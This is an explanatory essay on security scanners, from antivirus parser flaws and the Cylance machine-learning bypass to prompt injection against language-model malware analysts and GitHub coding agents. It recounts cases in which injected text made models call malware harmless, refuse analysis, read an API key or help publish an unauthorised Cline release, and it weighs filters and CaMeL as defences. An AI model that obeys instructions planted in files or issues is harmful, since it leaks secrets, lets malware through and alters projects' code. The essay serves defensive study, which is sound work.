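A month before the study appeared, O'Callahan (2017), a former browser developer, started a public argument with *Disable Your Antivirus Software (Except Microsoft's)*, which told Windows users to remove every antivirus product but Microsoft's. He wrote that he could safely say this because he had left Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Justin Schuh, who worked on security for Google's Chrome browser, had also complained that antivirus programs made browsers harder to secure.

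O'Callahan saw "negligible evidence" that the major products from other companies made users safer overall, and he thought they more likely did harm. He pointed to the flaws Project Zero had published. Digital Trends reports that antivirus programs had also blocked Firefox updates, so users went without important security fixes. Blocking updates would reduce the saving in the formula, because some attacks would succeed that an updated browser would have stopped.

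His advice applied only to computers with an up-to-date version of Windows. He conceded that on Windows 7 or XP, another company's product might leave the user "slightly less doomed".

People from the antivirus industry disagreed. In *The Living Dead Anti-Virus*, Pilz (2017) accepted that some vendors' code was insecure but called the advice to uninstall all products except Microsoft's "terribly wrong". Pilz had been director of testing at AV-TEST, a laboratory that compares antivirus programs. Cluley, in *No, disabling your anti-virus software does not make security sense*, warned against giving up the protection of antivirus software because of its flaws.

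Some critics pointed to tests in which Microsoft's product did worse than its competitors. In *A Followup About AV Test Reports*, O'Callahan (2017) examined one test where the product caught 1,570 of 1,619 samples, or 97 percent. Most of the others caught more, but he called the difference very small and didn't think such tests settled the question.

In the invented example, attacks would cost the company 20,000 a year without a scanner, so a product that caught everything would save 600 a year more than one that caught 97 percent. If a break-in through the scanner costs 1,000,000, a product that raises the yearly chance of one by 0.06 percentage points loses that advantage. Defender switches itself off when another antivirus program is active, so the increase is the other product's risk minus Defender's. The other product would have to be almost as safe as Defender, or safer, to be worth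 installing.

This calculation supports O'Callahan's view for up-to-date computers, but it depends on laboratory scores. If products differ more in everyday use than in the laboratory, a better one could save considerably more than 600. Microsoft's infection figures compare computers with and without working protection from any company, so they don't settle the question either. They are evidence against having no antivirus program, but O'Callahan did not recommend that.

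His exception for Microsoft became harder to justify after Project Zero published the JavaScript flaw in Defender's engine in May 2017, and after the series of Defender exploits in 2026. These make it doubtful that Defender's code is much safer than its competitors'. There is still an argument for using Defender, because Windows users already depend on Microsoft for the rest of the operating system, so relying on its scanner doesn't mean trusting another company with SYSTEM rights.

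Official advice mostly recommends protection against malware without naming a product. Cyber Essentials, the British government's scheme for basic security, includes it as one of five areas. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* notes that companies need to follow the scheme to win certain government contracts. A company can meet the malware requirement with antivirus software or by allowing only approved programs to run. The second option suits a machine that runs the same few programs every day, because it blocks unknown programs without parsing them in search of malware. It is much less practical for someone who often installs new software.

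Most home users get a scanner without having to choose one. Since Windows 8, Windows has turned on Defender when the computer first starts, and it prompts the user if protection lapses. According to Microsoft, more than half of the Windows 8 users without protection had an expired antivirus program, so someone who buys another product and forgets to renew it may end up worse off than someone who never bought one.

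### What does each repair remove?

A scanner's owner or maker can reduce p, the cost C of a break-in, or both. The main repairs differ in which kinds of failure they address:

| Repair | What it reduces | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage from a takeover, and some crashes | Misuse of powers, bypass |
| Memory-safe parser | Takeovers through memory errors | Misuse of powers, bypass, outage |
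| Moving out of the kernel | Crashes of the whole computer, damage from a takeover | Misuse of powers, bypass |
| Rebuilding files or requests | Bypasses that rely on odd structure | Takeover of the rebuilding program, misuse of powers, outage |
| Fewer formats | Takeovers and crashes in the removed parsers | Misuse of powers, and bypasses in the remaining formats |

With a sandbox like the one Microsoft announced for Defender in 2018, an attacker who takes over the scanner needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. If one in ten of these attackers can escape the sandbox (another invented figure), the chance of a full break-in falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. The average yearly cost in the example falls from 20,000 to 2,000, and the scanner is worth running again.

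The sandboxed process still decides whether a file is harmful, though, so an attacker who controls it can make it approve the next harmful file too. The scanner's maker could prevent this by starting a fresh process for every file, but scans would take longer.

The sandbox also doesn't stop the file-handling attacks that Nightmare Eclipse published in 2026, because they misused the privileged part of Defender, which stays outside the sandbox. Preventing this kind of misuse requires other fixes, such as restoring files with the user's own permissions.

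Writing a scanner's parsers in a memory-safe language such as Rust, Java or Go would remove the most common cause of the takeovers that researchers found in antivirus engines. These languages check every access to a buffer while the program runs, so a Rust version of Symantec's ASPack unpacker would not have copied 10,000 bytes into a 4,096-byte buffer.

But two takeovers of real products exploited code written in memory-safe languages. JODE, the decompiler in FireEye's device, is written in Java, and the library that read Excel files on Barracuda's gateway is written in Perl. Both programs ran commands from the file they were reading, and buffer checks don't prevent that. Nor would they have prevented Barracuda's original flaw, in which a file name became a shell command.

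A memory-safe program usually stops when it detects an invalid access, so a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a scanner may only crash it. This is normally better, because a restart fixes most crashes, while Barracuda's customers had to replace their gateways. An attacker can still crash the scanner repeatedly with the same file, so its operator has to decide what happens to files that the scanner can't finish checking.

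If CrowdStrike's software had run outside the Windows kernel, the company's mistake would probably have crashed only its own program. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a preview of an interface that lets selected security companies build products that run outside the kernel. Moving a scanner there reduces the damage from a failure, but to limit the damage from a takeover, its maker also has to remove its SYSTEM rights. The scanner also loses the early start and resistance to tampering that a kernel driver has.

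A program can rebuild a file instead of deciding whether it is harmful, by writing a new one that contains only simple, expected parts. A mail server could open a Word document in a sandbox, draw each page as a picture and send the recipient a PDF made from the pictures. This removes macros and hidden structures, even if no signature exists for them. The recipient's program never reads the original, so how it would have interpreted that file no longer matters. Akhavani and colleagues' program for web requests applies the same idea to multipart bodies.

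The rebuilding program still has to parse the malicious original, so an attacker may be able to take it over. It needs a sandbox at least as much as an ordinary scanner does. Rebuilding also removes things people want. An accountant can't use a spreadsheet that arrives as a picture, and a signed document loses its valid digital signature. Rebuilding suits documents that people only read, and it doesn't work for programs.

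The same comparison can be made for each parser to decide which formats the scanner should support. Suppose that one in a thousand of the attacks our scanner stops comes in an old archive format such as ZOO. The parser for that format then accounts for 10 of the 10,000 saved each year. If it adds 0.01 percent to the yearly chance of a break-in, it costs 100 a year, so removing it reduces the expected loss.

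The result depends on what the scanner does with ZOO files once it no longer parses them. If it lets them through, attackers will start using ZOO to get malware past the scanner, and this risk replaces the risk of a takeover. If it blocks them, the few people who still exchange ZOO files won't receive them. A company can usually block a format at its mail gateway if none of its staff needs it. A vendor with millions of customers can't know which formats they all need, but it could switch rare ones off by default and let customers turn them on.

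Scanner makers can combine these repairs, and the best combination depends on which failure would do the most harm. For an antivirus engine with SYSTEM rights, a sandbox and memory-safe parsers probably remove the most risk. A WAF mainly needs to interpret requests as the website does, so rebuilding the requests is more useful there. Updating copied libraries, leaving the compiler's checks on and giving the scanner fewer permissions are among the easiest repairs, and they need no new design.

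### Has AI found these flaws for defenders or attackers?

Attackers and defenders can use the same program to search a parser for crashes. The documented cases from 2026 are not enough to show which side has gained more from using AI to find flaws in antivirus parsers. The public description of May's heap overflow in Defender's engine leaves out whether a person or an AI system found it. Microsoft's record of more than 1,400 fixes in October is a total, which doesn't show how the flaws were found, how many were in parsers, or whether attackers had found any of them first.

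Hacktron's experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro is more specific, but it was about bypassing a WAF rather than finding memory errors. The model did well only when it could read the source code and test its attempts. If the same is true for parsers, vendors have an advantage when their code is secret, because they can search it before release. They have no such advantage with ClamAV, ModSecurity or the open-source libraries inside commercial products, because attackers can search that code just as easily.

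Finding a flaw first helps a defender only if the fix arrives in time. If a vendor updates its copied libraries as slowly as Symantec did, better bug-finding would mostly help attackers, because there would be more published fixes that the vendor had not yet installed.

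## What has happened when language models were used to inspect hostile input?

Researchers have repeatedly manipulated language models by placing text in the input the models were inspecting. In the most serious demonstrations, they reached passwords and private code, usually because developers had given the model, or a tool running beside it, more access than the inspection needed. Real attackers have tried this since 2025, but few confirmed successes are public.

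A related problem appeared in 2019, in an antivirus product that used machine learning but no language model.

### A score that harmless text could change

CylancePROTECT, which belonged to BlackBerry at the time, used a neural network to detect malware rather than relying on signatures. A parser extracted features, or measurable properties, from a program, and the network turned them into a score. Training adjusts such a network's internal numbers until it separates known malware from known harmless programs, so it can also recognise malware that nobody has written a signature for.

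On 18 July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber reported that it could improve a malicious program's score by adding material from a harmless computer game. The malware still worked as before. The AI Incident Database quotes the company's claim that the method worked for all of the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and for close to 90 percent of a larger set of 384.

As a simplified example, suppose a scanner blocks any file with 5 points or more, and a malicious program's suspicious features add up to 8. If features typical of a trusted game subtract 4, the total falls to 4 and the file passes. The OWASP rules for WAFs only add points for suspicious matches, so harmless text can't cancel a match.

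Skylight published its findings without informing Cylance first, according to Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal and affected only one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. In the company's own tests, the attack succeeded 50 percent of the time. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, put the researchers' success rate at about 85 percent in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), and considered the attack easy at either rate. Even at 50 percent, an attacker with four different malicious programs would have a 94 percent chance of getting at least one through, if the results were independent.

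The company released a fix within three days. It made the parser check for manipulated features, changed the network to detect when a few features outweighed the rest, and removed the features easiest to tamper with. It then asked SE Labs, a testing laboratory, to try the same techniques and some others on new malware samples. In September, BlackBerry Cylance reported that the updated product had detected every variation. The result is encouraging, but the company had commissioned the test, and its announcement doesn't give the number of samples.

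CERT/CC expected the fix to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find, but it thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave enough room for tampering. It based this judgment on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes tampering harder. It advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

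### Why text in a file can act as an instruction

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers can direct it with instructions in ordinary language, so it is easy to turn one into a scanner. Companies use language models to screen what people type into a chatbot, check web pages that another model has retrieved, sort suspicious emails and review changes to software.

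Malware analysts also use language models. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes tools that can sometimes explain a whole program within seconds. In other setups, the model works directly with the analyst's software, sometimes with permission to run commands on a computer.

An automated scanner that uses a language model typically extracts the readable text from a suspicious file and sends it to the model with a question, such as whether the file is harmful. In a prompt injection attack, the file's author includes a sentence that looks like an instruction. A model that doesn't strictly separate the question from the file's contents may follow that sentence (Fetterman, 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*).

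Prompt injection has a similar cause to SQL injection. Programs can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions, the question and the file as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where the untrusted part begins and train the model not to follow instructions there, but this only makes injections less likely to succeed. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes the lack of a dependable boundary as an architectural weakness of today's models.

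The damage from an injection depends on what the model controls. If the model only decides whether a file is harmful, a successful injection is a bypass. If the injection makes the model stop without an answer, it causes an outage, and the file gets through if the scanner fails open. Some models run as agents, which can also use tools, for example to read files, run commands or publish comments. An attacker who steers an agent can misuse those tools.

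### Malware addressed to an AI analyst

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained text telling an AI model to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both analyzed it as if the text were not there. The program seemed half-finished, so its author may only have been experimenting.

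Other malware authors had the same idea. Fetterman, of Cisco's security research group Talos, counts 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It includes a comment meant to persuade AI models that the script is harmless and needs no analysis. Over 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different attackers. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it works.

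In Talos's tests, which provide better evidence, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 percent of runs. That is much worse for defenders than Check Point's result, although it describes the best techniques rather than the average sample.

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect this kind of text because it has to be in plain language. An ordinary search can scan the same text as the model, but it also has to recognise the text as an instruction, and the same instruction can be worded in many ways. Finding such text in a program is a strong warning sign, since developers of harmless software have little reason to assure a malware analyst that it is harmless.

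In August 2026, ESET reported that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, had used a script against a target in Ukraine that contained a comment with no function in the program. ESET believes the group intended the comment to make an AI model refuse the task because of its safety training, and stop before it reached the malicious code. The attack would succeed if the system around the model treated a refusal as the end of the inspection, even if the model never judged the file to be safe.

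ESET also lists several malicious software packages from public collections that contained text aimed at AI scanners. Some of this text was meant to get a clean verdict, some was meant to cause a refusal, and one package contained so much filler that the rest might not fit in a model's context window. These cases don't show how often the attempts succeeded.

ESET advises companies to check code further when a model gives no answer, and not to let a single model decide whether code is safe, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」*. The further checks stop code from getting past inspection just because the model refused to analyze it, but attackers can still use refusals to create extra work for analysts.

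In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), Juraj Janosik of ESET says that other kinds of protection may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. ESET sells such protection, but CERT/CC, which had no product to sell, gave similar advice after the Cylance case.

### CodeRabbit and the tool beside the model

CodeRabbit is a service that uses a language model to review and comment on code changes that developers propose on GitHub. It also runs dozens of conventional analysis tools on the code. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers at Kudelski Security took over one of its production servers in January 2025 through one of these tools, RuboCop.

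RuboCop checks Ruby programs, and a project can supply extensions for it. CodeRabbit's server therefore ran code from the project it was examining, much as FireEye's decompiler had done ten years earlier. The researchers needed only a free trial account and a proposed change to their own project.

The server held keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the password to CodeRabbit's database, and the private key the service used to identify itself to GitHub. An attacker with the private key could have read and changed the code of CodeRabbit's customers, including code in private repositories.

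Amiet puts the number of exposed repositories at one million. This figure comes from CodeRabbit's website and probably includes projects on platforms other than GitHub, where the key would not have worked. But customers had installed the service on GitHub more than 80,000 times, and each installation could cover many repositories. The researchers tried the key on only a few installations, to confirm that it worked.

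While the researchers' code was running on the server, the language model posted a review correctly warning that the proposed change contained a critical security risk. Even a model immune to prompt injection would not have stopped the attack, because the attack didn't depend on the model's judgement.

CodeRabbit normally ran its tools in a sandbox but had left RuboCop outside it by mistake. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company switched off RuboCop within an hour of the report, replaced the exposed keys within three hours and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. It also added automatic checks to stop any service from running outside the sandbox. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

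Qodo, another AI code reviewer, had similar problems. Amiet (2026) reports in *How We Exploited Qodo* that the researchers obtained a key with administrator rights to the company's Amazon cloud and ran their own commands on the server that connected Qodo to GitHub. From there, an attacker could have changed customers' code. Amiet wrote in 2025 that some other vendors had never replied to the researchers and that their products were still vulnerable.

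### AI reviewers next to secrets

Many projects run an AI agent inside their build system, the automated process that tests and publishes their software. The agent might review proposed changes or sort issues, which are bug reports and requests that any GitHub user can post. It may therefore read a stranger's text while it has access to secrets, such as the passwords and keys that attackers stole through Trivy.

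In late 2025, the security company Aikido reported that real projects had workflows (series of automated steps) that inserted an issue's text directly into an AI agent's instructions. The text could lead the agent to change the project or reveal the project's keys. The affected agents included products from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

Other researchers reported injection flaws in three of these companies' agents between October 2025 and February 2026, according to BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code after 39 days, and GitHub fixed the one in Copilot after 24. The third flaw was in Google's Gemini CLI.

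Microsoft (2026) found another flaw in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's Claude model in GitHub workflows. Anthropic had put the tool that ran commands in a sandbox and removed secrets from its environment, but the tool that read files ran outside the sandbox. In a laboratory test, the researchers gave the model instructions that a stranger could have posted in a GitHub issue. The model followed them and read the API key for Anthropic's service. The instructions also got past the model's training not to reveal keys and GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials.

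The attack worked only because the model followed text it should have treated as data and ordinary code gave it access to a secret key it didn't need. On 5 May 2026, six days after the report, Anthropic blocked access to the files containing the key. Hostile text could still steer the model, but could no longer make it read the key from those files.

Microsoft advises developers never to combine three things in one workflow: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change something or communicate with the outside. A model that reviews strangers' code and posts comments should therefore have no access to secrets. This limits the damage even if every injection succeeds. The restriction is inconvenient because an agent that fixes bugs and publishes the result by itself usually needs all three.

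Further cases followed within weeks. On 1 June, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security published a flaw in Claude Code Action that could let an attacker gain write access to a public repository using it by opening one malicious issue. According to *AI Agent Prompt Injection in GitHub Actions* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026), Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days of the report and rated it 7.8 out of 10 for severity. Vazquez-Elsayed works for Tenki, which sells its own code reviewer.

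In July, Noma Security disclosed a flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an outsider could obtain data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one. The attack required an agent with permission to read repositories across the organisation. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no confirmed use of this method by real attackers.

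### What real attackers achieved

Attackers had tried to inject instructions into agents in public projects before Microsoft began its study. In one case, an agent followed the injected instructions and prepared a change that would have stolen login data from visitors to a documentation website. The project was a copy of the original, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice. A maintainer or an automated process would still have had to accept the change before it could harm anyone.

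In February 2026, an attacker reportedly used a malicious issue to steer an AI agent in the build system of Cline, an AI coding assistant, and eventually published an unauthorised version of the program. According to Tenki, this version installed another AI agent, which was not malicious, and the version was gone from the public package registry within eight hours. The attacker could have used the same access to send malware to everyone who updated Cline.

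Later that month, an automated program called HackerBot-Claw searched GitHub for badly configured workflows. It tried to inject instructions into a reviewer based on Claude, but the model detected the attempt and did not follow the instructions. The program had more success attacking workflows that ran code from strangers, which did not require fooling a language model. StepSecurity documents six attempts against one popular project within 18 hours. The first four failed for technical reasons, but the last two worked, and the attacker obtained a credential that allowed changes to the project's code.

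| Case | Did the model follow the hostile text? | What else went wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet malware, 2025 | No, in tests of two models | Nothing | Real attempt |
| CodeRabbit, 2025 | The attack didn't need it to | A tool ran outside the sandbox | Researchers' demonstration |
| Cline, February 2026 | Reportedly yes | The agent had broad permissions | Real attack |
| HackerBot-Claw, February 2026 | No | Other workflows ran strangers' code | Real attack |
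| Claude Code Action, April 2026 | Yes | File reading bypassed the sandbox | Researchers' demonstration |
| GitLost, July 2026 | Yes | The agent could read private repositories | Researchers' demonstration |

In every case here where someone reached secrets or changed software, the system around the model also had a weakness. Developers can fix those weaknesses with familiar methods, such as sandboxes and narrower permissions. These methods help less when a model only judges whether a file is malware, because a wrong verdict is enough to let the file through.

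The cases in the table can't show how common such attacks are, because researchers and journalists mostly write about the serious ones. For a better measure, Nakibly (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub's issues, proposed changes and comments for hidden text addressed to AI models and found 2,281 examples, or 16 per million items. According to HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, a Japanese news report on the study, only 43 of these were attacks on other people's agents, which works out to about one attack per 3.3 million items.

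The attacks were rare. About 44 percent targeted repositories of large companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and the most common goal was to steal credentials. The count excludes visible instructions, so the true number of attempts is probably higher.

The study also replayed the 43 attacks against five models. Four never followed the hostile instructions. The fifth, a small and fast model called gpt-5.6-luna, followed them in eight cases, or 19 percent. This matters because a project that receives thousands of issues has a reason to sort them with a small, cheap model. The other four models were tested only on existing attacks, often written for a different agent. An attacker who could test several versions against the target model would probably do better.

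### What do the filters stop?

Developers can put a filter in front of an agent to look for injected instructions before the agent reads them. The filter is often a language model, or a smaller model trained for this one task. Researchers usually got past a filter when they adapted their attacks to it instead of reusing known attacks.

Developers' own figures are more favourable but measure different things. In early 2025, Anthropic tested filters that screen both what users ask and what the model answers. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attempts to obtain forbidden information from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The attacker in these tests was the user, whereas a filter against prompt injection has to find a stranger's instruction inside a document that the user wants the model to read.

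Anthropic published figures for that task in August 2025, when it introduced a version of Claude that operates a web browser. Injected text succeeded in 23.6 percent of the tests without safeguards and in 11.2 percent with them. In November 2025, the company reported that an automated attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded about 1 percent of the time against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. It still called this a meaningful risk. All these percentages measure the model and its safeguards together, so they don't show how much the filter contributed. They also come from Anthropic's own tests of models it has since replaced.

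A filter's false alarms matter as much as its misses. At the attack rate Nakibly measured, a filter that caught every attack but wrongly flagged one harmless item in a thousand would raise about 3,300 false alarms for each real attack. The ratio would be better for the large companies that attackers prefer, but even there most alarms would probably be false.

Looking only for hidden text addressed to AI models would greatly reduce the number of alarms, but most would still be false. Of the 2,281 examples in the study, 67 percent came from projects coordinating their own agents, and fewer than 2 percent were attacks. Blocking all such text would mostly stop legitimate work, so a filter also has to take into account who wrote the text and its purpose.

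## Where does the comparison between language models and older scanners hold?

The comparison holds best for bypasses and misuse of the scanner's powers, where hostile text can cause a language model to make much the same mistakes as older scanners. It is weaker for takeovers, because injected text gives an attacker only what the software around the model allows. The biggest difference is that a programmer can fix a memory error by correcting the line of code behind it, while a model's misreading of an instruction can't be traced to a single line.

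| Failure | Older scanner | Language model | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | A file makes the scanner run the attacker's commands | Injected text steers the model's output | Partial: the attacker reaches only the model's own tools and data, and the text may work in some runs and fail in others |
| Misuse of powers | The scanner deletes or restores the wrong file | The model uses the right tool on the wrong target, such as a false email address | Close |
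| Bypass | The scanner classifies harmful input as harmless | The model does the same, sometimes because the input asks for that verdict | Close, but harder to repair |
| Outage | The scanner crashes, stalls or blocks legitimate use | The model refuses, runs out of room for the input or flags harmless text | Partial: the reported cases involve single files |

The flaw in Barracuda's gateway, which let a file name become part of a shell command, is the older flaw most like prompt injection. But the shell ran that command reliably, while even the best injections in Talos's tests failed in most runs.

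A scanner that uses a language model can also suffer an ordinary takeover through the code around the model, as CodeRabbit did. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono apply language-theoretic security to this code. Developers often ask a model to answer in a fixed format such as JSON, then parse the answer inside their main application without a sandbox. In their hypothetical example, an attacker who can influence the answer uses it to exploit a bug in that parser. They conclude that developers should define exactly which outputs a program accepts and check every answer against that definition. This protects the parser, but a wrong verdict in the correct format would still pass the check.

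### Willison's argument against guarding AI with AI

*You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (Willison, 2022) is an early argument against using one language model to guard another. Willison, a programmer who helped coin the term prompt injection, pointed out that the guard reads the same hostile text as the model it protects, so an attacker can address both. He quotes an injection that contains instructions for the main model to produce a specified output, followed by instructions for the injection detector to report that it found nothing.

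He also argued that a filter that works 99 percent of the time is useless against someone who searches for the other one percent. If each attempt has an independent one percent chance of success, 100 attempts give an attacker about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

SQL injection, by contrast, has a fix that always works, and a programmer who forgot to apply it somewhere knows what to do. If an injection gets past a filter model, its developers can train the model on that example, but they can't be sure that a differently worded one will fail.

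The history of older scanners supports Willison's point about memory errors. Symantec could fix its ASPack unpacker by comparing two numbers before copying, which would stop that overflow for every possible file. WAF vendors never had that certainty. Vercel, for example, kept updating its React2Shell rules but could never prove that the latest version was complete. In this respect, a model that inspects input is more like a WAF than an unpacker. But Vercel could trace a bypass to a cause, such as two contradictory labels in a request, and test whether the next version handled it, whereas a model's developers can usually only measure how often it fails.

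Developers have fixed some failures of this kind quickly by changing the code around the model rather than the model itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Code Action.

### A sandbox can't correct a verdict

A sandbox can keep a scanner away from other people's files, but it can't check whether the scanner's verdict is correct or prevent misuse of the actions it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still cause the system to send out confidential data in a plausible message.

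Language models have one advantage over antivirus engines, because an injection works only while its text is part of the model's conversation. An attacker who takes over an antivirus process can falsify its verdicts on later files as well. If the developer starts an empty conversation for every file, a hostile file can affect only its own verdict. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language for agents in which a program can open a temporary conversation and discard it afterwards.

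The damage also depends on what the model is allowed to return. Suppose ordinary code accepts only the answers "harmful" and "harmless" and discards everything else. The model then can't delete a file or print a password, whatever the input tells it to do. But if other software automatically adds any proposed change labeled "harmless" to a program, an attacker can get malicious code accepted by getting the model to return that label, even though the model has no tools.

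Many models have more access than this. Von Hippel and Miyazono obtained figures from Maitai, a company that routes its customers' requests to language models. About 33 percent of the requests involved tools, and 21 percent asked for structured output such as JSON. These figures cover all uses of language models by one company's customers, so the shares among scanners may be quite different.

### Different readers of the same text

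Parsing discrepancies also occur with language models. A model may receive characters that a person reviewing the same file can't see on the screen. The Rules File Backdoor attack, which von Hippel and Miyazono cite, used such characters to hide instructions in configuration files and make AI systems write malicious code. Ordinary code can remove invisible characters before the model reads the file, although some languages and emoji need them.

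The model can also receive less than the recipient sees. If the scanner extracts only a document's text, the model misses a sentence in a picture. If the scanner cuts off the end of a long file to fit the model's context window, an attacker can put the harmful part there, as with ModSecurity's ProcessPartial setting.

Two models can also react differently to the same text, as Nakibly found when replaying real attacks. A developer who puts a cheap filter model in front of an agent that runs on a different model therefore has a problem similar to that of two parsers that disagree, except that no specification defines the correct reading. Using the same model for both would reduce the differences, but an attack that gets past the filter would then probably work on the agent too. The same trade-off arises when an older scanner shares its target's parsing code.

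### The case for models as scanners

In a reply to Willison, Zabihi (2025) agreed that the filters of 2022 either blocked too much or were easy to trick, but argued that developers can now use AI to defend agents effectively. He runs a company that sells protection for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but good evidence supports parts of it.

A model can judge what a text means, while older rules only match patterns. Willison recalled web forums that tried to stop attacks by removing anything that looked like an HTML tag, which made it impossible to discuss HTML there. He expected a filter against prompt injection to reject his own article for the same reason. A capable model is more likely to distinguish an article about attacks from an attack, or a customer's question about %27 from SQL injection.

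Models have also resisted or detected attacks without needing a signature, as they did in the Skynet, HackerBot-Claw and CodeRabbit cases.

However, this ability is closely tied to the weakness. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) argues that language models blur the line between code and data by design, because this makes them flexible. Antivirus engines had a similar problem, because they needed the unpackers that contained many of their flaws. Talos's results show that well-written text can still mislead a model often enough to help an attacker.

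Developers can also reduce successful attacks by retraining a model. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested models made with JATMO, a method that fine-tunes a model that has never learned to follow general instructions. The attacks came from HOUYI, a program that keeps altering an injection until it works. The JATMO models resisted far more attacks than ordinary models did, but some attacks still succeeded, and the models that wrote better summaries tended to be easier to hijack.

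The benefit of training can also shrink when the attacks change. *AgentDyn* (2026) examined Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Attacks succeeded 1.9 percent of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and hides hostile instructions in the data, and 9.0 percent of the time on a newer benchmark. The newer attacks were harder, so the increase doesn't mean the training had no effect. But a developer can't assume that a low rate on one benchmark will hold against new attacks.

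Finally, a filter is rarely the only protection. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* recommends several layers and compares this with an earlier change in computer security, when defenders went from trying to prevent every attack to detecting and containing attacks. If a filter misses one injection in ten and the agent follows one in ten of those, one injection in a hundred succeeds.

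This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but they may not. In Microsoft's test of Claude Code Action, for example, the same instructions got past two layers. Another layer helps most if it fails for different reasons from the others.

A filter model that returns only a label adds less risk than an extra antivirus engine, which brings its own parsers. The model may miss an attack, but that attack would also have reached the agent without the filter. The filter still causes delays and false alarms, and it can do harm if developers trust it so much that they give the agent more access.

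How good a filter must be depends on the attacker. Willison accepted in 2022 that stopping 95 percent of attacks might be enough for some applications, but in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* he calls 95 percent a failing grade for web application security. Both can be right, because such a filter prevents most of the loss from a fixed number of copied attacks but is much less useful against one person who can keep trying until something works.

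### CaMeL: deciding before reading

In 2022 Willison wrote that he would trust only a clear, enforced separation between instructions and untrusted input. In 2023 he proposed a design with two models, which researchers at Google DeepMind developed into a system called CaMeL in 2025. CaMeL uses ordinary code to limit what untrusted data can influence, rather than trying to detect injections. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example like this one.

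A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a meeting reminder. A privileged model, which sees only this request, writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which reads the email but has no tools and must return an email address.

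An instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the program has no step for that and the privileged model never reads the email. This resembles the fix for SQL injection, where the database receives the command separately from the visitor's text.

But the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant would then use the correct tool but send the reminder to the attacker, like an antivirus program that follows a junction to the wrong folder. Willison acknowledges that his original design had this flaw. CaMeL addresses it by recording where each value came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it and anything calculated from it as untrusted. Before the program sends the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule, which might allow known contacts and require the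 user's approval for anyone else.

Somebody has to write these rules and keep them up to date. Users who get too many approval requests may start to approve everything.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's restrictions also prevent legitimate work. Three groups measured this in 2026 by running CaMeL on AgentDojo tasks without attacks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues compared it with their own extension of CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (2026), and *SecureClaw* (2026) compared it with a rival system. Garby and colleagues used only the 16 banking tasks, running each three times, but tested CaMeL both with and without its rules.

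| Test | Completed with CaMeL | Completed in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 tasks (51%) | 51 of 97 with CaMeLoT |
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 tasks (30%) | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 runs (38%) | 32 of 48 without CaMeL's rules |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 runs (38%) | 34 of 48 without CaMeL's rules |

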